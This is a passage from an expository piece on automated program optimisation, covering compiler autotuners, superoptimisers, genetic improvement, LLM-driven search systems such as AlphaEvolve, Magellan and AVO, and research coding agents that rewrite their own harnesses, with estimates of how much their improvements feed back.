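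Ansor fills in the details at random, then mutates and recombines the faster programs. A model trained on measured times can compare tens of thousands of candidates in seconds, so Ansor runs only the most promising ones on the chip. It then uses those results to improve the model.

Ansor's programs ran complete neural networks up to 3.8 times as fast as the best alternative on an Intel processor, 2.6 times as fast on an ARM processor and 1.7 times as fast on an Nvidia graphics chip. Ansor also needed fewer trials. For one image-recognition network, it took 1,892 measurements to match the speed of the programs that TVM's template tuner found after 31,272. For most operations, Ansor's best program lay outside the search spaces of the older tuners. For example, one test operation adds up the squares of a list of numbers, and only Ansor had a rule for splitting that addition among processor cores.

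Zheng and colleagues checked whether the larger space was responsible by restricting Ansor's search method to a space much like that of the handwritten templates. On complete networks, this version produced slower code than every other variant they tested, including one that sampled the large space at random.

Ansor reduced the work of defining a search space, but people still wrote the rules, the patterns for dividing loops into blocks and the permitted mutations. It made poor use of the special matrix circuits in Nvidia's chips, because these need patterns that its rules do not generate. Users can add rules for such cases, so a person has to extend the space this way before Ansor can exploit a new kind of hardware.

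### Learning a rule inside the compiler

Inlining copies a function's code into the places that call it. This can make a program larger, because it adds copies, or smaller, because the compiler can simplify each copy. LLVM's developers had spent years adjusting the rules for when to inline. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced those rules with a small neural network.

The network received 11 numbers about each call, including how many other places use the function and how large the surrounding program is. It first learned to imitate LLVM's existing rules. The training system then repeatedly compiled code from an internal Google search application of more than 28,000 modules, varying the decisions slightly each time, and rewarded the network when the machine code was smaller. Compared with LLVM's own setting for minimising program size, the best network made the search application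 5.94 per cent smaller, and reductions elsewhere reached 7 per cent. It also shrank software it had not trained on, including the Clang compiler.

A machine had produced a better rule than the one people had refined for years, and the rule improved the compiler's own code. But people had already identified the yes-or-no decision that the rule governed. Trofin and colleagues also kept the code that carries out the inlining, so a poor choice by the network could make a program larger than necessary but not incorrect.

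Trofin and colleagues deliberately kept people involved in improving the network. It does not learn while programmers use the compiler, because the same source code should always produce the same machine code. If the network performs badly on a program, they suggest that engineers add that program to the training data. If this does not help, the engineers look for information the network is missing, and as a last resort they bring in a machine-learning expert to change the training method.

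### Autotuning in 2025 and 2026

Much current work concerns kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips and do most of the computing for AI models. Many programmers write them in the language Triton. According to *tritonBLAS* (2025), Triton's autotuner tries every configuration the programmer lists. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports that thorough tuning of one widely used kernel took nearly 24 hours for each type of chip. Saved results help only if exactly the same situation recurs, which is a problem for chatbots because the length of the messages they receive constantly changes.

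Developers have sometimes replaced autotuning with methods that depend on people who know the hardware. PyTorch's *portable paged attention in helion* reports that the developers of one kernel chose its settings with simple if-else statements because they found Triton's autotuning too limited for production use. tritonBLAS avoids the search by calculating good settings from a mathematical model of a particular AMD chip.

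The team behind PyTorch, the main software library for deep learning, has taken the opposite approach with Helion, a language that builds the search space from the programmer's code. A single instruction to process data in tiles makes the tuner try different tile sizes and loop orders. The team says a typical search takes around ten minutes and tests thousands of configurations. As with Ansor, Helion's designers decided which choices each instruction adds to the search.

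Several recent improvements make these searches faster. Helion's current default method trains a model during the search to pick promising configurations, and on one kernel it finished in about five minutes instead of nine. A talk at DevConf.US (2026) described starting the search from settings that had worked for similar inputs, even if the kernel's code had since changed. This cut the tuning time for a matrix multiplication from 1,238 seconds to 92, with no loss of quality across seven kernels. *WarmTuner* (2026) applies a similar idea to compiler settings. Other researchers improve the search method itself. *Tuning the Tuner* adjusts the method's parameters, and *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (2025) uses a language model to write new search algorithms, but in both cases users still define the search space.

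Better search has not necessarily led to much faster programs. PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds* compares Helion's default tuner with one guided by a language model. The new tuner tested about a tenth as many configurations, but its kernels were on average only 0.9 per cent faster. Testing fewer configurations is very useful to a developer waiting for a result, but the small speedup suggests that the default tuner was already finding configurations close to the best in the search space.

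### Searching for new instruction sequences

A superoptimiser searches sequences of machine instructions for one that does the same job as existing code but is shorter or faster, and it doesn't need a list of settings. Massalin's original superoptimiser, from 1987, tried every possible sequence in order of length.

The superoptimiser's best-known discovery was a way to compute the sign of a number (−1, 0 or 1) in four instructions, without the comparisons and jumps a programmer would normally use. The first instruction doubles the number, which moves its sign into the carry flag, a single bit that processors use when adding long numbers. The second turns that bit into −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise. The third negates the doubled number, which sets the carry flag unless the number was zero. The fourth doubles the second instruction's result and adds the flag, giving −2 + 1 = −1 for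 a negative number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero and 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive one.

This kind of search becomes too slow as sequences get longer. With 100 possible instructions, there are 10^8 sequences of length four, and a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under two minutes. For length ten there are 10^20, which would take about three million years. STOKE, from 2013, reaches longer sequences by making random edits. It keeps most of the edits that help and a few that don't, so that it can get out of dead ends. As Zheng and colleagues note, it still handles only code without loops. A loop may run any number of times, which makes it much harder to check that two versions always give the same answer.

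Souper searches for replacements for short stretches of the intermediate code that LLVM produces before machine code. It uses an automatic solver to prove that a replacement is correct for every input. In 2017, its developers reported that Souper had made the Clang compiler about 4.4 per cent smaller, and that compiler engineers had added some of the optimisations it found to LLVM by hand.

Superoptimisers are the best counterexample here to the sceptics' premise that tools only apply rules people have given them. Souper found replacements that nobody had specified, and some became permanent rules in a compiler. But each rule covered only a few instructions. A superoptimiser can find a faster way to compare two numbers, but it has no practical way to discover that a program should use a different sorting algorithm.

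### Mutating existing source code

Genetic improvement can handle much larger programs because it changes only a few of their lines. In the best-known example, William Langdon and Mark Harman of University College London improved Bowtie2, a program that finds where short pieces of DNA belong in the human genome. Their system kept a population of patches, each a list of edits such as deleting a line or copying one from elsewhere in the program. It tested the patched versions on DNA data, then mutated and combined the best patches. On new data from the same type of sequencing machine, the evolved program ran on average more than 70 times as fast as the original.

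The 70-fold figure depends heavily on the data and the starting point. A follow-up, *Which is faster* (2013), ranked the evolved program first, followed by the older Bowtie, Bowtie2 and a rival called BWA. The evolved program was more than four times as fast as BWA. Since ordinary Bowtie2 also beat BWA, the evolved program's lead over Bowtie2 must have been smaller than its lead over BWA, and presumably far below 70-fold.

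*Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (2022) offers a more informative comparison because it used a DNA sequence alignment program that existed in versions from before and after experts had optimised it. Evolutionary search made the earlier version 30 times as fast, a gain similar to the experts'. This would save a great deal of skilled work, but the size of the gain depends as much on how slow the original was as on how good the search is.

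Genetic improvement usually builds its edits from code already in the program, so it can rearrange ideas more easily than introduce new ones. Langdon, Lam and colleagues (2015), in *Improving CUDA DNA Analysis Software with Genetic Programming*, got around this by giving the system new code that people had developed separately. With this code to graft in, the system made one critical kernel more than 100 times as fast.

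Checking is a bigger weakness than program size. These systems judge a patch by running it on examples, so a change that fails only on unusual inputs can pass. The Bowtie2 project aimed to make the program faster without losing too much accuracy, so the evolved version didn't have to give the same answers as the original. Souper's changes are small enough for it to prove them safe, but proving the same for a patched program of many thousands of lines is far harder.

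### How fast compilers improve with people working on them

In 1998, Todd Proebsting made a rough, slightly mischievous estimate of what compiler research had achieved. After about 36 years of work, switching on a compiler's optimisations made typical programs about four times as fast. Compiler research had therefore doubled the speed of programs every 18 years, a gain of about 4 per cent a year. Computer hardware was improving by about 60 per cent a year at the time.

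*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested Proebsting's estimate on standard benchmarks. Optimisation made programs that mostly handle whole numbers 3.3 times as fast, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. Scott calculated that these gains averaged about 2.8 and 4.9 per cent a year over 45 years of research.

A 2022 blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law*, compared two releases of one compiler instead of a single release with its optimisations on and off. Code from LLVM 11 generally ran 10 to 20 per cent faster than code from LLVM 2.7, released ten years earlier, but compiling with optimisation took about twice as long. The post jokingly revised the law to one doubling every 50 years. It tested only one graphics library, which its programmer had already optimised carefully, leaving less for a compiler to improve.

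Most objections to these measurements imply that the true rate is higher. Scott points out that his compiler used some optimisation techniques even with optimisation switched off, so the measured difference is too small. Computational Complexity's blog post *moores law of code optimization* (2015) mentions that some optimisations later moved into hardware and so no longer count as compiler progress. Good optimisation also lets people write in convenient high-level languages with little loss of speed, a benefit that timing programs doesn't measure. Still, these objections don't come close to explaining the gap between 4 per cent and 60 per cent.

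By this measure, the 1.33-fold speed-up that Fursin and colleagues got from searching GCC's settings equals about seven years of compiler research. But the search can produce this speed-up only once for a given program, compiler and processor. Compiler research produced smaller gains year after year because people kept writing new optimisations, which also gave autotuners more to search.

### Does the search level off?

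A search through a finite set of programs must eventually level off, since one of them is the best. How soon this happens is important, and it varies. *CompilerGym* (2021) gave different search methods an hour to choose and order LLVM's optimisations. A greedy search, which tries every next step and takes the best, improved the code by factors of 1.053, 1.267 and 1.059 on three measures. Random search reached 1.048, 1.278 and 1.078. Such similar results from different methods suggest that the outcome depended more on the set of possible programs than on how it was searched, although an hour may have been too short for the methods to show a difference.

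Other searches were still finding improvements when they stopped. In *Compiler Auto-tuning through Multiple Phase Learning* (2023), the tuners found faster programs in 6,000 seconds than in 2,000. However, the last gains can take a lot of computation. A tuner in *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) compiled each program an average of 37,424 times to beat LLVM's standard setting for small code size by 5.8 per cent.

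A larger search space doesn't automatically produce better results. *Synergy-Guided Compiler Auto-Tuning of Nested LLVM Pass Pipelines* (2025) nests LLVM's optimisations inside one another, as newer versions of the compiler allow. OpenTuner gained an average of only 0.28 per cent in this space. Many of the combinations that general-purpose tuners generated were invalid, and others made the code worse. The researchers designed a method that did better by first learning which optimisations were harmful and which worked well together, and then searching only sensible structures.

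In nearly all these systems, people made the additions that raised the limit on what the search could achieve, such as Ansor's rules, the grafted DNA code and new compiler optimisations. Souper is the clearest exception, but its additions were tiny. An autotuner could get past its limit if it could generate a new kind of choice, write the code for it and add it to its own search space. Systems such as AlphaEvolve and Magellan use language models to attempt the code-writing step.

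## Whether language models can supply new optimisation ideas

Language models can suggest changes that nobody has written into a search space, such as replacing a slow program's sorting algorithm. Many of the suggestions are wrong or useless, so researchers pair the model with an evaluator.

### Searching with a pool of programs

FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, was an early success for this approach. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe its cycle:

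1. The system picks two programs from a pool, favouring short ones with high scores, and shows them to the model with the better one last.
2. The model writes a third version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, discarding it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer.
4. Programs that pass go into the pool, and the cycle repeats.

FunSearch keeps its pool varied by dividing it into "islands" that evolve separately. Periodically, it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from the better half.

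The team tried FunSearch on cap sets, a problem in pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three in a line. Mathematicians want to know how large one can be. In eight dimensions, there are about 3^1,600 possibilities. The researchers wrote a program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The model had to write only the function that gives each point its priority. Starting from a function that treated all points alike, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions. The team's experiments typically used around a million samples from the model.

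FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how quickly cap sets grow with the number of dimensions, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program responsible and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, so they looked for symmetrical solutions and improved the bound further. People recognised the value of a pattern the machine had produced, much as Lenat did with some of EURISKO's designs.

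AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can edit whole programs. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind explains in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution* that FunSearch needed a researcher to supply a template for the algorithm and AlphaEvolve does not. It also needs to test far fewer candidates than FunSearch. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model generates many ideas and a more powerful one adds better-considered suggestions. In tests on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and beat it in 20 per cent.

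AlphaEvolve discovered, among other things, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The earlier figure comes from a method the mathematician Volker Strassen found in 1969, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making 15 successive changes to improve a program that searches for such methods.

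People still have to define the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator. Users also write a description of the problem and a simple starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

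### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of its own language models. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication, which made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster. Google DeepMind reported that this reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

These two figures imply that the kernel had taken up about 5.3 per cent of the training time. Running 23 per cent faster means taking 1/1.23 = 0.813 of the original time, which saves 18.7 per cent of the kernel's time. For that to save 1 per cent of the total, the kernel's share must have been 0.01/0.187 = 0.053.

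The answer is approximate. Alexander Novikov of DeepMind told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23 per cent. If he meant that the time itself fell by 23 per cent, the share was about 4.3 per cent. The 1 per cent saving is also rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, the share was between about 3 and 8 per cent.

Eliminating the kernel's running time entirely would have cut training time by only about 5.3 per cent. If AlphaEvolve could make the same kernel 23 per cent faster again in every round, the first round would save 1 per cent of the original training time, the second 0.81 per cent and the third 0.66 per cent, because each round would start with a faster kernel. The return coefficient, k, would therefore be 0.81 even on this very generous assumption. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to work on other parts of the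 training process.

Cutting training time also does not make Gemini better at finding the next improvement. Google could spend the saved time training the model further, but 1 per cent more training would make little difference. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, since Google DeepMind says optimising such kernels now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

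A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system had proposed an efficient but counterintuitive circuit that went into the next generation of chips. In two days it had found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It had also made Spanner, Google's large database system, write 20 per cent less data to storage for each byte users ask it to save. The update has no new figure for Gemini's training time. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, presumably because fewer people had already worked on that model's speed than on Gemini's.

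### Writing new rules for a compiler

*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEvolve to compilers. Its first task was inlining, which means deciding when to copy a function into the code that calls it. In *MLGO*, a neural network had learned to make this decision. In *Magellan*, a language model instead wrote the rule as ordinary C++ code inside LLVM.

The language model selects the factors a rule uses, but leaves its numbers open. For example, it might write a rule that favours functions below a certain size, with the size as a setting. An autotuner then tries different values, and Magellan passes the best result to AlphaEvolve, which writes new versions of the rule. Each new rule can bring new settings with it, so the language model extends the autotuner's search space, which only people did in Ansor and most of the other systems described earlier.

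All but the last of these experiments started with a rule that never copied any function:

| Aim | Method | Result compared with LLVM's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller program | Combine 38 measurements that people had chosen, for 1.5 days | 4.27% smaller |
| Smaller program | Write the whole rule, for 1.5 days | 5.23% smaller |
| Smaller program | Write the whole rule, with an autotuner, for about 5 hours | More than 5% smaller |
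| Faster Clang | Gemini 2.5 Pro with an autotuner, 60 rounds | 2.4% slower |
| Faster Clang | Gemini 3 Pro with an autotuner, 100 rounds (about a week) | No faster |
| Faster Clang | Gemini 3 Pro, starting from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule | 0.61% faster |

The 38 measurements helped at first, but the search that used them soon levelled off, and the model that wrote the whole rule overtook it after starting further behind. The autotuner saved time because it could try new numbers without rebuilding the compiler, and the share of candidates that failed fell from over 65 per cent to 13 per cent.

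One of the resulting rules has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten version, although LLVM's version has to serve more purposes. Magellan's rule reduced the size of more than ten Google programs by an average of 8.79 per cent, compared with 8.52 per cent for the neural network. The two perform almost equally well, but engineers can read and edit Magellan's rule like any other code. The rule readily copies functions that the program uses only once, because the compiler can then delete the original. It also favours functions that only read data, because copying them often leaves more code to delete. Compiler writers already knew these concepts, but Magellan found a better way to combine and weigh them.

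Speeding up Clang was much harder, because the comparison version already had profile-guided and link-time optimisation, which had taken the easier gains. A stronger language model beat LLVM's rule when it started from the weaker model's best attempt, but not when it started from scratch. One gain therefore made another possible. But it was the researchers who decided to restart the search that way, and a Clang that is 0.61 per cent faster barely speeds up the search for the next rule.

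Magellan's other results were mixed. For register allocation, the choice of which data to keep in a processor's fastest storage, it found a very simple rule that performed 0.15 per cent worse than the handwritten one. On a task in XLA, a compiler for AI programs, it improved on handwritten rules by 7 per cent. *AI-PROPELLER* (2026) applies the same method to Propeller, a Google tool that, like BOLT, rearranges a program's machine code.

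People still choose the compiler decision to improve, mark the code that the model may edit and supply the programs for testing. As in *MLGO*, LLVM's existing checks prevent a bad rule from making programs incorrect.

### Seven days on one kernel

In AlphaEvolve, a fixed program chooses which candidates to show the model and when to test them. Engineers at Nvidia built a system called AVO, in which a coding agent makes those choices. Chen, Ye and colleagues (*AVO*, 2026) ran it for seven days without human intervention to optimise attention, the operation that a language model uses to relate each word to the others. Attention takes up a lot of computing time, and experts had spent months optimising it for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

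The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, could read chip manuals and the source code of FlashAttention-4, a leading attention kernel. It wrote kernels, timed them, diagnosed failures and decided what to try next. A kernel that produced wrong results scored zero. Over the week, the agent tried more than 500 approaches and saved 40 versions of the kernel. The final version was up to 3.5 per cent faster than cuDNN, Nvidia's library, and up to 10.5 per cent faster than FlashAttention-4. For some shorter inputs, it was no faster than either.

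Progress came in jumps with flat stretches between them. The five largest gains came at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. The team measured the last three separately. The table estimates when each one appeared, as if the agent had saved versions at regular intervals:

| Version | Estimated day | Change | Gain when each word can use all others | Gain when it can use only earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
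| 20 | 3.5 | Remove a check that made threads wait | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| 30 | 5.3 | Start a correction step before all multiplications finish | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 33 | 5.8 | Share out the chip's fastest storage differently | 2.1% | About 0% |

Attention kernels keep a running total and sometimes have to rescale it. Version 19 checked whether rescaling was necessary and skipped it if not, but the check forced groups of threads to wait for one another. Version 20 always rescales, multiplying by 1 when nothing needs to change. The extra multiplications take less time than the waiting did. Programmers often avoid checks in this way, and Massalin's superoptimiser did something similar in 1987. The agent had to work out that this known technique would help here and that it would allow a faster way of keeping the threads in order.

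The seven versions after version 33 brought no comparable gain, and the Nvidia team says the overall curve shows diminishing returns. But the work did make it easier to adapt the kernel to another form of attention, which took the agent only about 30 minutes. The result was up to 7.0 per cent faster than cuDNN. The team gave AVO a further week on each of two less familiar kernels. One became up to 4.1 times as fast as a version from an expert-written library, and the other took about 5 per cent less time than Nvidia's version. As with genetic improvement, the size of a gain depends heavily on how good the original was.

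The agent often got stuck, fixing one error only to expose another, or alternating between a fast but incorrect kernel and a correct but slow one. AVO has a supervisor that detects when this happens, reviews the whole run and suggests new directions. In 24-hour tests on two other kernels, the versions found with the supervisor took 47 and 32 per cent less time to run than those found without it. Removing the manuals and example code made much less difference. The supervisor automated some of the redirecting that the researcher did in Wang and colleagues' biology project, although people wrote the supervisor.

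### Comparisons with people

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI system. The faster version must pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

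This is close to the test proposed earlier for a self-improving agent, which gives an old and a new version the same job. The newer model is clearly a much better optimiser, but both models started from the same slow code, so the new one did not have to find improvements that the old one had missed. The human figure of 4 times is not a limit, since a person with several weeks could presumably do much better. People at Anthropic trained the newer model, so its improvement over the older one does not show that Claude improved itself.

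Karpathy's autoresearch started from a program that an expert had already tuned. An agent repeatedly edited the code that trains nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot, and kept the changes that improved the trained model. In about 700 experiments it found some 20 useful changes, which reduced the time for a full training run by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The average saving was just under 0.6 per cent for each useful change. Only about one experiment in 35 helped, but Karpathy did not have to supervise them.

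People have worked on a similar task in the NanoGPT speed records, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia chips. Within a year of the first record in May 2024, human programmers cut the time from 45 minutes to about three. Many of their improvements were small, but one of the larger ones was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which helped to cut the record from about 31 minutes to 25. The 15-fold improvement is far larger than autoresearch's 11 per cent, but the contest began with a less carefully tuned program and many people worked on it for much longer.

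None of these tests required the machine to decide which problem was worth solving. Anthropic describes one that came a little closer, in which Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed all the experiments. Two human researchers had spent about a week closing 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Their method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, so it may work well mainly in that experiment.

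### What the useful changes contain

A higher score does not show whether the model had a new idea or found better numerical values. To study this, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems like AlphaEvolve in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. The runs covered 16 mathematical and programming tasks, with 100 rounds in each. A language model sorted every edit into one or more of nine types, and people checked a sample.

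The most common type of edit changed numerical settings. Edits to a program's structure were rarer but had 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that added an existing software library had the highest odds, at 3.58 times, although the automatic sorting of edits was unreliable for this type. People wrote those libraries, so the model's contribution was choosing where to use them.

Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and gave them to an ordinary autotuner. In 13 of 15 cases, the autotuner matched or beat the best program from the whole run within 24 trials of different numbers. In one case, the language-model search had reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while the autotuner reached 0.886 from an intermediate program. The language model therefore contributed most early on, by supplying a structure worth tuning. Much of what it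 did afterwards was tuning that an autotuner could do more efficiently, which is why Magellan gives that part to an autotuner.

The systems also repeated themselves. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in almost every run. The final program was typically only four to six steps from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds did not lead to it. These runs used cheaper models and simpler harnesses than Nvidia's, and a system that keeps a record of its failures should waste less effort. Still, they show that scores can keep rising through a long run that produces very few ideas.

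### The exponent of matrix multiplication

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast the work of multiplying matrices must grow as they get larger, one of the main questions about matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n × n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by 8. Strassen's method takes about n^2.81, so doubling n multiplies the work by 7. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. By 2024, mathematicians had lowered the upper bound on it to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. The main theorem of OpenAI's paper, which Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, states that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. At that power, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8.

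OpenAI had released the faster method in October. It came from a connection between matrix multiplication and polynomial multiplication, within a theory Strassen had developed. Several mathematicians soon re-proved the result in their own ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) set out an algorithm that uses it.

The November paper gives OpenAI's proof that no method can do better. The proof supposes that a better method exists and uses it to repeatedly shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. According to companion papers from OpenAI, these networks cannot become as small as the repeated shrinking would make them, which would rule out the better method. OpenAI also reports a formal version of the result in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

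This goes well beyond AlphaEvolve's result on the same problem. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method repeatedly to larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79, slightly better than Strassen's 2.81 but far worse than the 2.371 that people had already reached. AlphaEvolve found a better solution of a familiar kind, whereas OpenAI's model discovered a faster method that experts had missed for decades, and most people did not expect the answer to be 9/4.

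It will probably not make any program faster soon, because the exponent describes how the work grows as matrices become very large and ignores constant factors. Suppose the ordinary method takes n³ operations and a new one takes C × n^2.25, where C is a fixed number. The new method needs fewer operations only when n^0.75 is greater than C, so n must be greater than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the matrices must have more than 10,000 rows, which is a practical size. If C is a million, they must have more than 100 million rows, and storing one such matrix at two bytes per number would take 20 million gigabytes.

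Counting operations also leaves out much of what determines speed on a real chip. Moving numbers in and out of memory takes time, and AI chips have special circuits for the ordinary method, so Maier expects no change to practical computing. By contrast, AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for Gemini by dividing a multiplication into better-sized pieces, without any advance in theory.

### Whether machines can produce new concepts

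The sceptics argued that each advance in programming tools needs a new concept and that tools do not produce new concepts. The 9/4 proof makes the second claim very hard to defend. A sceptic could reply that the model only combined ideas from mathematics that people had written. That is partly true, since the proof builds on Strassen's theory, but it is also true of most human mathematics. If combining known ideas in a way that overturns experts' expectations does not count as a new concept, few human advances would count either.

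The first part of the argument also looks weaker. Magellan's rule and Nvidia's attention kernel beat experts' work mainly by applying known techniques with unusual thoroughness. Anthropic argues that AI research is similar, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. This helps explain how machines can contribute so much even if they don't yet often produce important new ideas. It does not show that incremental progress could continue indefinitely without such ideas. One reason to doubt that it could is that gains levelled off towards the end of Nvidia's seven-day run.

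Lenat had to invent a language before EURISKO could make useful changes to its rules, whereas the users of AlphaEvolve and AVO mostly had to say what they wanted and build a reliable way to measure it. That can still take months, but they can reuse a good evaluator for many rounds and with later models.

The optimisations also did little to improve the systems that produced them. FunSearch's language model stayed fixed throughout, and Nvidia's faster attention kernel did not make the agent better at programming. An agent that could rewrite its own harness might use some of its ideas to get better at finding new ones.

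## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can work on its own harness as it would on any other program. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish such agents from systems like AlphaEvolve, which improve other programs. They count an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps a change to itself, uses that change in later coding work (on the same task or a new one), and does that work better because of it. To test whether the change helped, they recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy under the same conditions, on tasks not used in the update.

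Eric Zelikman and colleagues published an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model for better versions of a given program and keeps the one that scores highest. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved other programs. The improver got better on average from one round to the next with GPT-4, but got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

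### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark test. Their first agent combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The system then went through the following cycle 80 times:

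1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many children lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. A routine that the researchers wrote analyses the parent's code and its logs from the benchmark, and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own harness, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising children attempt another 140.
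5. Any child that still works goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

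The changes were sensible but ordinary. They let the agents view part of a file instead of all of it, and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. The agents also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with parts of the design removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a smaller set of tasks:

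| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; each edit builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The decisive test for self-improving agents is whether later agents produce better successors than the first one did. The version in which the first agent does all the editing comes close to testing this. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, while the full system continued to improve. Just over half of the successors in the full system could still edit code, compared with about a third when the first agent did the editing.

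These results allow a rough estimate of the feedback. The gain on SWE-bench was 19 points with the first agent as the editor and 30 with self-editing. If feedback of strength k multiplies a gain by 1/(1 − k), then k = 1 − 19/30, or about 0.37. The Polyglot figures give 1 − 14/24, or about 0.42. Neither figure is precise, because benchmark points are not equally hard to gain. Still, three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap there. Later agents were better editors, but the feedback was well below 1, the level needed to sustain itself.

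The archive made an even bigger difference than self-editing. Without it, one bad edit damages every agent that follows. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

### Choosing which agent to build on

SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, appeared at about the same time as the Darwin machine and chooses its editor more greedily. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA tests its agents and makes the best one the editor. One part of that agent looks through the archive and proposes an improvement, another part writes it, and an independent check follows. The last row of the table above shows the result of imitating SICA's rule inside the Darwin machine. This version did about as badly as the one whose editor could not improve.

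Both systems are designed on the assumption that an agent with a higher score will have better descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is only weakly true. The correlations between the measures that the Darwin machine and SICA use and the eventual performance of an agent's descendants were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

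The Huxley machine scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools every task that members of the clade have attempted and calculates the share they solved. Suppose each agent attempted 60 tasks. Agent A solved 30 and its two children solved 20 and 22, so its clade solved 72 of 180, or 40 per cent. Agent B solved only 24, but its two children solved 33 and 36, so its clade solved 93 of 180, or 52 per cent. The Huxley machine would usually build on B, even though A itself solved more tasks. This measure correlated with the descendants' later success at 0.63 and 0.78.

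Some clades have few results, so the system allows for uncertainty instead of simply taking the highest success rate. For each agent, it draws a random number from a range centred near the clade's success rate, then picks the agent with the highest number. The range is wider when there is less evidence, so an untested branch gets an occasional chance.

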